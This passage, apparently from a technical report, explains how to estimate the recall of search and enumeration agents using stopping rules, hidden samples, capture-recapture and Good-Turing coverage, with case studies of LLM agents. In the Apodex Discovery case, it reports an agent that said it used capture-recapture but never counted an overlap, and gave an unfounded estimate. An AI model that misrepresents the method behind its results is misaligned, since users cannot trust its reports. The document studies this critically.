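The simpler approach in the last column gives no such confidence and is also biased. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a reviewer aims for 50% recall and stops after finding half of the hidden documents. With ten hidden documents, recall at that point averages about 45%.

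Their rule guarantees 80% recall with 95% confidence at every sample size, but a larger sample lets the search stop sooner, with less unnecessary reading beyond the target. They tested this on nine categories of Reuters news articles, with 100 random samples of each size. For one category, the longest run with 14 hidden articles required 14 times as much reading as the longest run with 30. For rare categories, however, the smallest sample required the least reading overall. Only 0.24% of the articles were about Algeria, for example, so finding each one to hide meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

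### Testing the remainder

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen sample at the end instead. When the reviewer thinks the search is nearly complete, the software stops ranking and the reviewer reads documents drawn at random from those left. A statistical test is then used to calculate how likely the sample would be if recall were still below the target. The test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of drawing a certain number of relevant documents from a finite collection without putting any back.

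In the earlier example, the search found 800 relevant documents and left 99,000 unread. If recall is below 95%, at least 43 relevant documents must remain, since 800 ÷ 843 is just under 95%. With 43 remaining, a random sample of 2,000 unread documents has about a 42% chance of including none of them, so finding none doesn't justify stopping. The sample would need about 6,700 documents to reduce that chance to 5%. For a recall target of 99%, the reviewer would have to rule out 9 remaining relevant documents, which takes a sample of about 28,000 with no relevant documents to reach the same 5% chance.

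Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tried the method 100 times on each of 21 sets of documents from past reviews, with a target of 95% recall at 95% confidence. They also tested a shortcut that treats the latest batch of ranked documents as if it were a random sample.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the remainder | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Latest ranked documents treated as a sample | 1.0% | 17% on average |
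| Estimating the total at the start | 39.7% | most often none |
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% on average |

The two statistical rules met their target but saved little reading, especially when relevant documents were rare. One collection had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When the search had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were still unread, and the reviewer had to rule out that three or more of these were relevant. That would take a random sample of about 3,200 unread documents, or 63% of them, with no relevant documents in the sample.

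The method repeats its test as the reviewer reads, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen leave the formal correction for repeated testing to later work. In their simulations, the rule stopped too early close to 5% of the time, as intended. The shortcut also assumes that the ranked documents are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, which is reasonable when software ranks a fixed collection and never shows a document twice.

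Many reviewers don't report what rule they used to decide when to stop reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined reviews from three organizations that publish research syntheses. In 96 of these reviews, software had excluded studies that no person had read, and 57 of those reviews did not state when the reading stopped. There is also no agreed standard for when to stop, according to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*.

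Some recent stopping rules don't aim for recall. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) bases stopping on whether the documents read so far contain enough information to make a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading and usually led to the same conclusion as using all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) similarly bases stopping on how useful the resulting decision is expected to be. These rules suit an agent whose list is only a step toward a decision, such as whether a market is crowded. They don't help a user who needs every item, because a missing item can matter even if it wouldn't change the conclusion.

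### What agents can use

All the guarantees require random sampling from a closed collection. This may be possible for an archive or database with a complete list of record numbers, or for a website with a complete sitemap. The evaluator can then sample records the agent did not list and check whether any meet the user's condition.

An error as large as the one in Xie's baseline may take only a few dozen checks to expose. Suppose an archive has 10,000 documents, 630 meet the condition, and the agent lists 100 of them and claims to have found them all. The 530 it missed make up about 5.4% of the 9,900 unlisted documents. A random sample of 60 unlisted documents would contain at least one of them about 96% of the time, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Certifying that a nearly complete list is complete takes thousands of checks.

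A language model could label the sample, which would make large samples affordable, but its mistakes would affect the estimate. In the example with 99,000 unretrieved documents, the sample of 2,000 contained 10 relevant ones. If the model finds all 10 but also accepts 0.5% of the irrelevant documents, the count rises to about 20. The estimate of missed documents then doubles to 990, and estimated recall falls from 62% to 45%. When relevant documents are rare, someone should therefore recheck every document that the model accepts. If the model rejects relevant documents, the search looks more complete than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method can allow for these rejections when the user knows the smallest share of relevant documents that the labeler will recognize. Conformal calibration relies on labeled examples that resemble the new task.

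A web search engine returns the pages that rank highest for a query rather than a random draw, so a sample of its results favors prominent pages and leaves out anything beyond the agent's reachable set. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's shortcut would be especially misleading because an agent's latest results often repeat items it already has.

Even if an engine allowed random draws, the target population would usually be too rare for them to help. Suppose the engine indexes a billion pages, and 530 of them each describe a different company missing from the agent's list. By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to read about 5.7 million random pages without finding any such company to conclude that fewer than 530 were missing. On the real web, one company may appear on many pages, so an estimate of missed pages would also not give the number of missed companies.

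Hiding a sample is more practical, because the hidden items can come from a different source than the one the agent searches. An evaluator could draw 50 companies at random from an official register, check that they meet the condition, and let the agent search the web without seeing them. If the agent finds 45 before it stops, its estimated recall is 90%. The estimate covers only companies like those in the register and is valid only if the agent can't copy the register. The 95% guarantee would also require the evaluator, rather than the agent, to end the search when the agent had found the required number of hidden companies. Vinogradov and colleagues' test with 22 known drugs has a similar design, but the drugs were not a random sample.

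When no such list exists, an evaluator can compare the results of separate searches or look for missing items where they are most likely to be. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a capture-recapture formula for the comparison. Blair and Maron looked for missing items by dropping one search term at a time and adding synonyms, which would work with any search engine that lets users exclude words. Like pooling several systems' results, their method can set an upper limit on the agent's recall, as it did for the lawyers, but not a lower limit.

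## Capture-recapture: estimating a total from repeated finds

When no outside list exists, an evaluator can run two separate searches and count the items that appear in both. A larger overlap suggests that fewer items are missing. Capture-recapture methods use the overlap to estimate the total. They come from wildlife studies, in which biologists mark and release some animals, catch a second group later, and count how many are marked. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used the idea to study plaice in 1896, and Frederick Lincoln described a version of it in 1930.

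Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2018), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, call a set hidden when nobody can list its members directly, giving examples such as homeless people, drug users and war casualties. The items an agent is asked to list are hidden in the same sense when no register or database covers them.

### Two searches and their overlap

Suppose search A finds n₁ of the N items that exist, search B finds n₂, and m items appear in both lists. If search B is just as likely to return an item whether or not search A found it, then A's items should make up the same share of B's list as they do of the whole population:

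m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N.

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

If search A finds 100 items, search B finds 80, and 40 are in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 40 | 60 |
| A missed it | 40 | 60 (estimated) |

Half of B's items were already in A's list, so A's estimated recall is 50%. By the same reasoning, B's is 40%. The combined list has 140 items, or 70% of the estimated total. The evaluator can count every cell of the table except the last, which is estimated by multiplying the two single-search cells and dividing by the overlap (60 × 40 ÷ 40).

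The estimate becomes erratic when the overlap is small. Two searches that find 10 items each give an estimate of 50 if they share two items and 100 if they share one. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

For the same three cases, Chapman's formula gives about 39, 60 and 120. With larger lists, the formula makes little difference. For the searches that found 100 and 80 items, it gives 198.5 instead of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of about 166 to 231.

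Epidemiologists use Chapman's formula to estimate how many cases of a disease go unrecorded. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* describes the procedure. Researchers match patients across data sources, estimate the total, and subtract everyone who appears in at least one source, which leaves an estimate of the cases that every source missed.

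### Items seen once and items seen twice

An agent usually makes many queries rather than two, and its log records how many times each item appeared in a query's results. Each appearance is a sighting. The number of items with exactly one sighting is f₁, the number with exactly two is f₂, and the unknown number with none is f₀. The statistician Anne Chao showed in the 1980s that f₁ and f₂ are enough to estimate a minimum for f₀.

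To see why, suppose at first that every item is equally easy to find and turns up λ times on average. If the sightings follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, the expected numbers are

f₀ = N e^(−λ),  f₁ = N λ e^(−λ),  f₂ = N (λ² ÷ 2) e^(−λ).

Dividing neighboring terms gives λ in two ways, as f₁ ÷ f₀ and as 2f₂ ÷ f₁. Setting these equal gives f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2f₂).

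In real searches, some items are harder to find than others. The ratio f₁ ÷ f₀ is then the average λ of the items with no sightings, and 2f₂ ÷ f₁ is the average λ of the items with one. Items that nobody has seen are, on average, at least as hard to find as items that turned up once, so the first ratio can't be larger than the second. Rearranging gives Chao's lower bound:

f₀ ≥ f₁² ÷ (2f₂).

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, prove this with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and include a correction for the number of searches, which matters when there are only a few. They also show that the bound is close to the true number when the unseen items and those seen once are about equally easy to find, even if the common items vary widely in how easy they are to find. The common items provide almost no information about what is missing, because the searches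 were very likely to find them anyway.

Suppose an agent's log contains 250 sightings of 100 distinct items.

| Times the item turned up | Items | Sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 16 | 32 |
| Three or more times | 44 | 178 |
| Total | 100 | 250 |

The estimated number of unseen items is at least 40² ÷ (2 × 16) = 50. The total is therefore at least about 150, and the agent has found at most about 67% of the items.

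The inequality holds for expected numbers, so an estimate from one log can exceed the true total by chance. With the variance formula that Chao and Colwell give, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 122 to 212. The lower end is more useful. Even allowing for chance, at least 22 items are probably missing, which would put recall at no more than 82%. The true total could be above 212, because the interval is for an estimate of the minimum total.

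The agent can use the same counts to estimate how much work remains. It has made 250 sightings so far. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, it would need about 380 more to find 135 of the estimated 150 items, and about 2,060 more to find them all. If the missing items are harder to find than those seen once, it would need even more.

### Why 84% coverage is not 84% recall

Ecologists and computer scientists often use another measure of completeness, Good-Turing coverage, which is easy to confuse with recall. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method behind it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

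Take one of the 250 sightings at random and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been a new find only if its item had no other sighting, which is true of 40 of the 250. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new item is therefore about 40 ÷ 250, or 16%. Good-Turing coverage is the chance that it will be of a known item:

1 − f₁ ÷ n = 1 − 40 ÷ 250 = 84%,

where n is the number of sightings.

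In this example, 84% of future sightings should be repeats, although the agent has found at most about 67% of the items. The figures differ because common items account for more of the sightings. Fifty unseen items would share the remaining 16% of sightings, an average of 0.32% each, compared with 0.84% for the known items.

An agent that mistook the 84% for its recall would put the total at 100 ÷ 0.84, or 119. That would be correct if all the items were equally easy to find, but then the log would not normally contain so many items seen once alongside others seen many times. If the unseen items were only half as easy to find as the estimate of 50 missing items assumes, 100 would be missing. Recall would then be 50%, but Good-Turing coverage would still be 84%.

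The gap can grow as a search continues. Suppose the 44 common items had turned up 1,928 times instead of 178, for a total of 2,000 sightings, while the counts of rare items stayed the same. Good-Turing coverage would rise to 98%, so almost every new result would be an item the agent had already found. But Chao's estimate would still be at least 150, which means a third or more of the population would still be missing.

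Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, point out another limitation. A 16% chance of something new could come from many extremely rare items or from one fairly common item that the search happened to miss. They therefore estimate how common the most common unseen item could be. In the simplest version, if at most M items exist and each has its own fixed chance of turning up in any one of n independent searches, then with 95% confidence no unseen item has a chance above

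ln(M ÷ 0.05) ÷ n.

With 1,000 items and 100 searches, the bound is 9.9%. The user can be fairly sure that the agent has found every item that would turn up in at least a tenth of such searches. The bound does not limit how many rarer items the agent has missed. Colombi and colleagues derive tighter bounds, including some for populations with no known maximum size.

### How the estimates go wrong

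The table shows what happens to the Lincoln-Petersen estimate when its assumptions fail. In every row, 200 items exist.

| Situation | A found | B found | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 100 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Both searches favor the same items | 100 | 80 | 60 | 133 |
| Half the items are easy to find and half are hard | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 |
| Search B steers away from A's items | 100 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
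| Each list also contains 20 different false items | 120 | 100 | 40 | 300 |
| Ten shared items have different names in the two lists | 100 | 80 | 30 | 267 |

Two searches can tend to return the same items because they use the same search engine, similar queries or the same language model. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the estimate is too low. The extreme case is the earlier example in which ten similar queries all returned the same 40 of 400 companies. Each of those 40 was found ten times, so f₁ is zero and Chao's formula gives an estimate of zero missing companies.

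Unequal visibility lowers the estimate even when the searches don't influence each other. In the third situation, each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 easy items and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. Whether search A finds a particular item doesn't affect whether search B finds it, but both lists contain mostly easy items, so they overlap more than they would if all items were equally easy to find. Together the searches find 115 items, which is 92% of the estimated total but 57.5% of the true total.

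Chao's formula, with the correction for few searches, gives the same 125 for these two lists. But more searches help. The formula would give about 177 after five searches of the same kind and 200 after twenty. By then every easy item has turned up many times, and only the hard ones contribute to f₁ and f₂. An evaluator who suspects unequal visibility should run many separate searches and see whether the estimate keeps rising.

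Sensible search strategies can also bias the estimate upward. If an agent excludes the companies it already knows from its next query, it will find new ones faster, but the overlap will no longer indicate how many companies exist. Dividing searches by region or language causes the same problem. A search for French companies and a search for German ones will have almost no results in common, however thorough they are.

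False items raise the estimate because different searches seldom produce the same false item, so most appear only once. In the example with 100 items and 250 sightings, ten invented companies would raise f₁ from 40 to 50 and Chao's estimate of the total from 150 to 188. Duplicates can raise it more. If four of the 16 companies seen twice appeared under a different name each time, the evaluator would count them as eight companies seen once. With f₁ at 48 and f₂ at 12, the estimate would be 104 + 96 = 200.

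Tests on real data have found the same weakness. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), a paper on the number of errors left in a dataset after people have cleaned it, reports that existing species estimators were unstable when workers flagged errors that were not there. In genetic sequencing, copying errors can create species that don't exist. When Colombi and colleagues simulated this kind of contamination, stopping rules based on coverage sometimes ended the search too early and sometimes demanded far more sampling. Their own rules remained stable because extra rare categories matter little when the goal is to find common ones.

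These biases can cancel out. If an agent's searches all favor prominent companies and its list contains many unmerged duplicates, its estimate might be close to the truth by accident. An evaluator should therefore remove false items and merge duplicates before calculating the estimate, because the remaining errors will then mostly lower it. The result is more trustworthy as a minimum, though it could still be too high if items found by one search are less likely to be found by another.

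### Asking a crowd for every item

Database researchers faced a similar problem before language-model agents, when they collected lists from people. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent to name one member of a set. They wanted to know when to stop collecting answers for a database built this way. Across more than 25,000 tasks, they compared a method that assumes every item is equally popular with two of Chao's methods that don't, the lower bound and an estimator that starts from Good-Turing coverage and adjusts for how unevenly the answers are spread.

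The methods worked well for the 50 US states. The estimates settled near 50 after about 150 answers, while the crowd took an average of 225 answers to name every state. So the methods can estimate the size of a set before the list is complete. Workers named some states much more often than others, starting with large ones such as California and New York, but the imbalance was too small to distort the estimates much.

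For the 192 countries then in the United Nations, the answers were more uneven, and the method that assumed equal popularity gave totals that were clearly too low. Chao's methods did well on average, but individual runs varied a lot, and the estimates often rose above 192 partway through a run before falling again. The team traced some of these high estimates to a few enthusiastic workers, whom they call streakers.

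A worker rarely gives the same answer twice, so a very active worker (a "streaker") can add dozens of countries that nobody else has named yet. These single sightings raise the formula's estimate of how many items remain unseen. If one worker supplied every answer without repeats, every item would have one sighting, and the coverage-based estimate would be infinite. In simulations, the problem nearly disappeared with more than about ten workers. Limiting how many single sightings the most active workers could contribute also removed most of the overestimate in the worst runs.

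An agent's final list names each item once, so a list of 100 items has f₁ = 100 (items seen exactly once) and f₂ = 0 (items seen exactly twice). When f₂ is 0, Chao's formula becomes f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2, which gives an estimate of 4,950 unseen items here. That estimate is an artifact of leaving repeats off the list. To use these methods, an evaluator needs the log of separate searches, including every time a known item turned up again.

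All the methods failed on ice cream flavors. A few flavors were very popular, many were rare, and new ones were still arriving when the experiment ended, so the estimates never settled. Trushkowsky and colleagues measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is zero when all items are equally popular. It was about 0.5 for the states, 0.7 for the countries and 5.8 for the flavors. They conclude that predicting a total makes no sense for such a set, and quote Good's view that statisticians can usually estimate only a lower bound, because there may always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

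For sets like this, they recommend predicting what a little more searching would yield. If u items are unseen and together they have a probability c of being the next sighting, the expected number of new items in the next k sightings is

u × [1 − (1 − c ÷ u)ᵏ].

In the example with 250 sightings, c is 16%. If 50 items are unseen, the next 50 sightings should produce about 7.4 new ones. If 100 are unseen, they should produce about 7.7. The forecast hardly depends on the total, which is the hardest part to estimate. A user can therefore decide whether seven more companies are worth collecting another 50 sightings without knowing how many companies exist. But someone who needs a complete list can't use the forecast this way, because many rare items can remain unseen even when the yield is low.

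### Items that no search can reach

All the estimates so far assume that every item has some chance of turning up. An agent's search tools may never return a company with no website, or one whose only page is in a language the agent doesn't use. Overlaps between searches can't reveal such items, so the estimates cover only the items the agent can reach.

Suppose 300 items exist and the agent's tools can return only 80 of them. Two searches find 60 and 48 items, with 36 in common.

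| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Items in the combined list | 60 + 48 − 36 = 72 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 60 × 48 ÷ 36 = 80 |
| Apparent coverage | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% |
| Actual recall | 72 ÷ 300 = 24% |

The estimate correctly gives the number of reachable items, 80. Search A found 75% of them, search B found 60%, and both found 45%, as expected if the searches are independent. The lists contain no false items. If the agent reports 90% coverage on this basis, its recall gap is 66 percentage points and its implied denominator is 80.

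The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either. With Chapman's formula, it runs from about 72 to 88, which is a precise estimate of the number of reachable items, not the total. More searching makes this worse. Once the agent has found all 80 reachable items several times, the estimate will be 80 with almost no uncertainty and apparent coverage will be 100%, but recall will be 26.7%. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, extra searches raised the estimate to the true total because even the hard items had a 10% chance of turning up each time. Extra searches can't do that here because 220 items have no chance of turning up.

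An overlap estimate, like a pool of several systems' results, can therefore be evidence against a claim of completeness but can't confirm one. If the estimate equals the number of items found, that shows only that the agent has probably found everything its tools return for those queries.

An evaluator can correct the estimate with a random sample from an official register, as in the hidden-sample method described earlier. The Lincoln-Petersen formula works as long as one of the two lists is a random sample of the whole population, even if the other is badly biased. If the register covers all 300 items and the agent found 72 of them (24%), then a random sample of 50 names from the register should include about 12 that the agent found. The estimate is then 72 × 50 ÷ 12 = 300.

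Serial numbers can also reveal items that a search did not return. During the Second World War, analysts at the American embassy in London used the numbers on captured German equipment to estimate how much Germany was producing. Cheng and colleagues give the formula for items numbered from 1 upward. If k randomly chosen items have a highest number of X, the estimate is

N̂ = X(k + 1) ÷ k − 1.

If an archive numbers its records consecutively and the highest number in a random sample of 20 is 4,500, an agent can estimate that the archive has about 4,724 records without finding any of them twice. But this estimate includes records that don't meet the user's condition, and an agent that mostly finds recent, high-numbered records will overestimate the total.

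### Web pages, farms and medical studies

In the late 1990s, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. Physics World's *Researching the Web* (1998) reported their estimate of 320 million indexable pages as of December 1997. Of the six engines they compared, HotBot covered the most of these pages, at 34%, and Lycos the least, at 3%. Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder ran similar experiments at about the same time and estimated roughly 200 million pages, so the method produced quite different totals.

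Lawrence and Giles later estimated that the web had 800 million pages. The journalist Rachel Chalmers noted at the time that the web may not have grown that much, because they had also changed their method. Instead of comparing engines, they picked internet addresses at random and checked each for a web server. The new leader, Northern Light, covered 16% of the larger total, or 128 million pages, while the earlier leader had covered 34% of 320 million, or about 109 million. The leading index had grown, but its coverage fell by about half because the denominator had grown more.

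Some of that growth was real, but the first figure was probably also too low. Search engines tend to find pages that many others link to, so their indexes overlap more than random samples would. The estimate also excluded pages that no engine could find. Adrian Dobra and Stephen Fienberg reanalyzed the data in 2004 using a statistical model that allows for some pages being easier to find than others.

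A list from the web can also help to check an official register. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service surveyed farms that sell food locally. Many of these farms are small and short-lived, so it is hard to keep a complete list of them. The service drew one sample from its own list of farms and another from a list scraped from the web, and used the overlap to estimate how many farms both lists had missed. Farms with websites may be more likely to be on the official list, which would make the estimate too low. Websites that outlast their farms would make it too high unless the survey removed them.

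Medical researchers have used the method to check whether a literature search missed any studies. In *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, Airey, Spoor and colleagues aimed to estimate how many randomized trials were missing from a register of diabetes research. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* describes a test on one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. The team searched the Medline database for trials published there between January 1984 and October 1994, and separately searched the journal by hand.

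A Medline search and a hand search make a good pair because someone who reads every issue should be about as likely to notice a trial that Medline has indexed badly as one it has indexed well. The result still applies only to that journal, since the hand search could not find trials published elsewhere.

Pairs of databases are less independent. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* tested such a rule on four medical databases, looking for trials of tools that help doctors manage osteoporosis. Large databases cover many of the same journals, so they are likely to miss the same trials, which could make the rule stop a search too soon. In a review of quality indicators for adult trauma care, researchers found 40 articles through online searches and reference lists, and capture-recapture suggested that they had missed only three (95% confidence interval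 0 to 6). But often-cited articles may also be easier to find online, so these two sources may not be independent either, and the true number missed could be higher.

Even many separate searches can miss the same studies. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings of Children* examined 25 reviews of medical scans of children with COVID-19. Together, the reviews covered 17 studies, and a new search found 11 more that met the criteria. The most recent of the largest reviews included nine of the 28.

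Most of that shortfall came from timing. Of the 19 studies missing from that review, 15 came out after its search, which probably overlooked only the other four. The search therefore found nine of the 13 studies that existed at the time, a recall of 69%, compared with 32% against the later total. Capture-recapture assumes that the population stays the same between searches. If an evaluator compares searches made months apart in a fast-growing field, new items reduce the overlap, and the estimate overstates what the earlier search missed.

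## Capture-recapture with language-model agents

Researchers have only recently begun to apply capture-recapture to the items that language models find. Most of these researchers have no independent count of the same items, so it is hard to tell how accurate their estimates are.

### The semiconductor supplier study

*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) describes a search for companies that make semiconductor equipment, the attempt closest to an ordinary enumeration task. The system downloads web pages and uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the companies, products, industry sectors and places on each one. Software links these entities into a graph, looks for sparse parts of the graph, such as a sector with few companies, and searches for pages that might fill them. The model makes fewer decisions than it would in a typical agent, but the problem of judging completeness is the same.

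In the February 2026 version of the study, the system read 213 pages in five rounds and found 765 entities.

| Round | Pages read | New entities | Entities so far | New entities per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 48 | 302 | 302 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 223 | 525 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 90 | 615 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 56 | 150 | 765 | 2.7 |

The yield fell until round 4 and then rose. A user who stopped after round 4 because new finds seemed to be running out would have missed 150 entities, including 52 of the 157 companies.

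Qi and colleagues estimated the total with Chao's formula. Of the 765 entities, 669 had one sighting (f₁) and 54 had two (f₂), which gives

- unseen entities = 669² ÷ (2 × 54) = 4,144
- estimated total = 765 + 4,144 = 4,909
- estimated coverage = 765 ÷ 4,909 = 15.6%

The arithmetic is correct, but the counts behind it are doubtful. Nine entities already had two sightings in the first round, so the study must have counted repeats within a round. Pages in the same round often link to each other and are not separate searches, so counting these repeats would tend to make the estimate too low. Steering each round toward gaps in the graph would tend to make it too high, because the system avoids what it has already found. Unmerged duplicates would also tend to make it too high. The matching rules were designed for company names, so a sector listed as "chemical mechanical planarization" on one page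 and "CMP" on another could count as two entities with one sighting each.

The study also reports a bootstrap interval of 565 to 1,127, found by recalculating the estimate on random redraws of the data. This interval can't be right, because it excludes the estimate of 4,909 and its lower end is below the 765 entities already found. This may be because a simple bootstrap can draw the same sighting twice, which makes an entity seen once look like one seen twice. With these counts, that would center the redrawn estimates near 750. Chao and Colwell's variance formula gives an interval of about 3,800 to 6,400.

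### Why the two coverage figures can't confirm each other

Qi and colleagues also compared the results with a list of 195 semiconductor equipment companies, of which the system had found 20, or 10.3%. This figure isn't good evidence for the 15.6% estimate, even though the two are close, because it covers only companies. The 15.6% also covers products, sectors and places, and companies made up only about a fifth of the entities found.

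A fair comparison would need f₁ and f₂ for companies, which the overall counts don't determine. Suppose 100 of the 157 companies were sighted once. If 40 others were sighted twice, the estimated total would be 282 companies and coverage would be 56%. If only five were sighted twice, the estimated total would be 1,157 and coverage would be 14%.

At least 137 of the 157 companies were not on the company list. They could be extraction errors, companies from other industries, or genuine suppliers that the list lacks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss small firms, which are the ones they most wanted to find. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would put the total at 157 × 195 ÷ 20, or about 1,531, if all 157 companies were genuine suppliers and the list were a random sample of suppliers, but neither condition is likely to hold.

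The conference version, from March 2026, reports a smaller crawl of 144 pages and 664 entities. Qi and colleagues fit a curve to the number of entities found after each round. The curve levels off at 1,136, which would make the smaller crawl 58% complete. They describe the curve as an independent check on Chao's estimate, but both use data from the same crawl. The difference between 58% and 15.6% suggests that the choice of method matters more here than how much the system searched.

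### An agent that named the method but didn't use it

*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the true total was known. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a group of sources held, using small samples on a fixed budget. Its instructions were to use capture-recapture, because some sources contained copies of each other's documents.

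The agent drew about 30 documents from each source and had a model judge their value. In one source, 9 of the 30 were high-value. The agent assumed that each source held about 100 documents, multiplied by the share that were high-value, and added documents from a package it had bought. It estimated 108 high-value documents, with an interval of 75 to 145, but the true number was 1,505. The agent named capture-recapture in its work but never counted an overlap, even though it had downloaded the digital fingerprints that would have identified repeated documents.

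A separate reviewing model, which could not see the true answer, noticed that the assumed source size rested on no observation. Wang and colleagues passed this criticism to the agent and ran the task again. This time it made 450 draws from the same source and found 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao's formula gives

391 + 336² ÷ (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498.

The agent made similar calculations for the other sources, deducted 3% for duplicates and added the package. Its new answer was 2,471, with an interval of 2,129 to 2,813. The error fell from 93% to 64%, and the score for the estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.30. But the first answer was too low and the second too high, and neither interval contained the true number.

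The second answer may have been too high because the agent estimated the number of documents of every kind, not only the high-value ones. In describing the second run, Wang and colleagues don't mention multiplying by the share that was high-value. They give the source sizes as 451, 463 and 1,498, which add up to 2,412. Deducting 3% leaves 2,340, already well above the true total of high-value documents.

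It is also unclear how accurate the estimate for the largest source was. Wang and colleagues give 1,498 as both the agent's estimate and the source's actual size. An exact match is very unlikely when the standard error is about 200, so they may have repeated the estimate in place of the true size.

This was also one of the better results. Wang and colleagues repeated 51 weak attempts at this type of task with criticism from the reviewing model. Scores rose in 27, fell in 21 and stayed the same in three, but the study had no comparison group of attempts repeated without criticism. Users can check whether an agent has applied the method by asking for f₁ and f₂ along with its estimate, since an agent that has only named the method will not have them.

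### KnowSum and what a model can name from memory

Capture-recapture can also estimate how many items a model could name without searching. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called KnowSum. It sends a model the same request thousands of times, removes answers that an outside source doesn't confirm, merges different names for the same item, and counts how often each item appears. It then uses a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method to predict how many new items would appear if the requests continued.

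The estimated total is

N̂ = items named so far + new items expected in the next t × n answers,

where n is the number of answers so far and t is how far ahead to predict. For human diseases, the team asked each model 3,000 times for 50 diseases and set t to 100. The formula therefore uses 150,000 answers to predict the results of another 15 million, so small errors in the counts could have a large effect.

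The team used the Human Disease Ontology, a reference database of 11,872 diseases, to confirm and merge the answers. The share of the estimated total that each model named can therefore be compared with the share of the database it named.

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share of estimated total | Share of database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% | 15.0% |
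| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 763 | 763 | 100% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 54% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 97% | 2.5% |

KnowSum estimated that Qwen had named every disease it would ever name, but these were only 6.4% of the diseases in the database. The estimate leaves out diseases the model would never name, so an agent that used it as the denominator would report 100% coverage with 6.4% recall.

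An agent with web search can find items that its model couldn't list from memory, but the model still writes the queries. If a type of supplier isn't in the model's training data, the agent may never search for it. Li, Xin and colleagues also warn against asking a model directly how many theorems it knows, because the answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

The same limit applies when items come from several sources. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's method to estimate how many useful fragments of prompt text they had not yet found. They collected fragments from the web, from a model's suggestions and from prompts optimized by another program. They state that the estimate covers only what these three sources could still produce. The estimate also depends on their rule for merging fragments, which is based on word overlap.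 A stricter rule would leave more fragments seen only once and raise the estimate.

### How independent agents' searches are

Two runs of the same agent are not independent searches. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with a list of bugs that people had identified. Another model found a listed bug 5% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna had missed it in all nine of its runs, and 87% of the time when Luna had found it in every run. Random selection at the same recall would have given 12–17%. Overlap between such agents would make a capture-recapture estimate of the total too low.

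In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the best four of eight agents together found all but one of the vulnerabilities that any of the eight found. All eight missed another 23, far more than independent errors would predict, so the small gain from adding agents was not evidence that few vulnerabilities remained.

Low overlap doesn't prove independence either. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research agent the same cybersecurity request ten times. Each report named about 162 entities, such as companies, hacker groups and security products. A typical pair of reports shared 12% of the entities named in either report. New entities were still appearing in the tenth report.

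Two reports of that size would share about 35 entities, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be about 750. But the request didn't ask for a complete list, so the 750 would estimate how many entities this agent tends to mention, not how many exist. Pykälä and Kaski's name-merging software also sometimes counted versions of the same AI model as one entity and sometimes as several, which affects the measured overlap. Hacker groups and countries overlapped most, and security products hardly at all, so an evaluator should make a separate estimate for each kind of entity.

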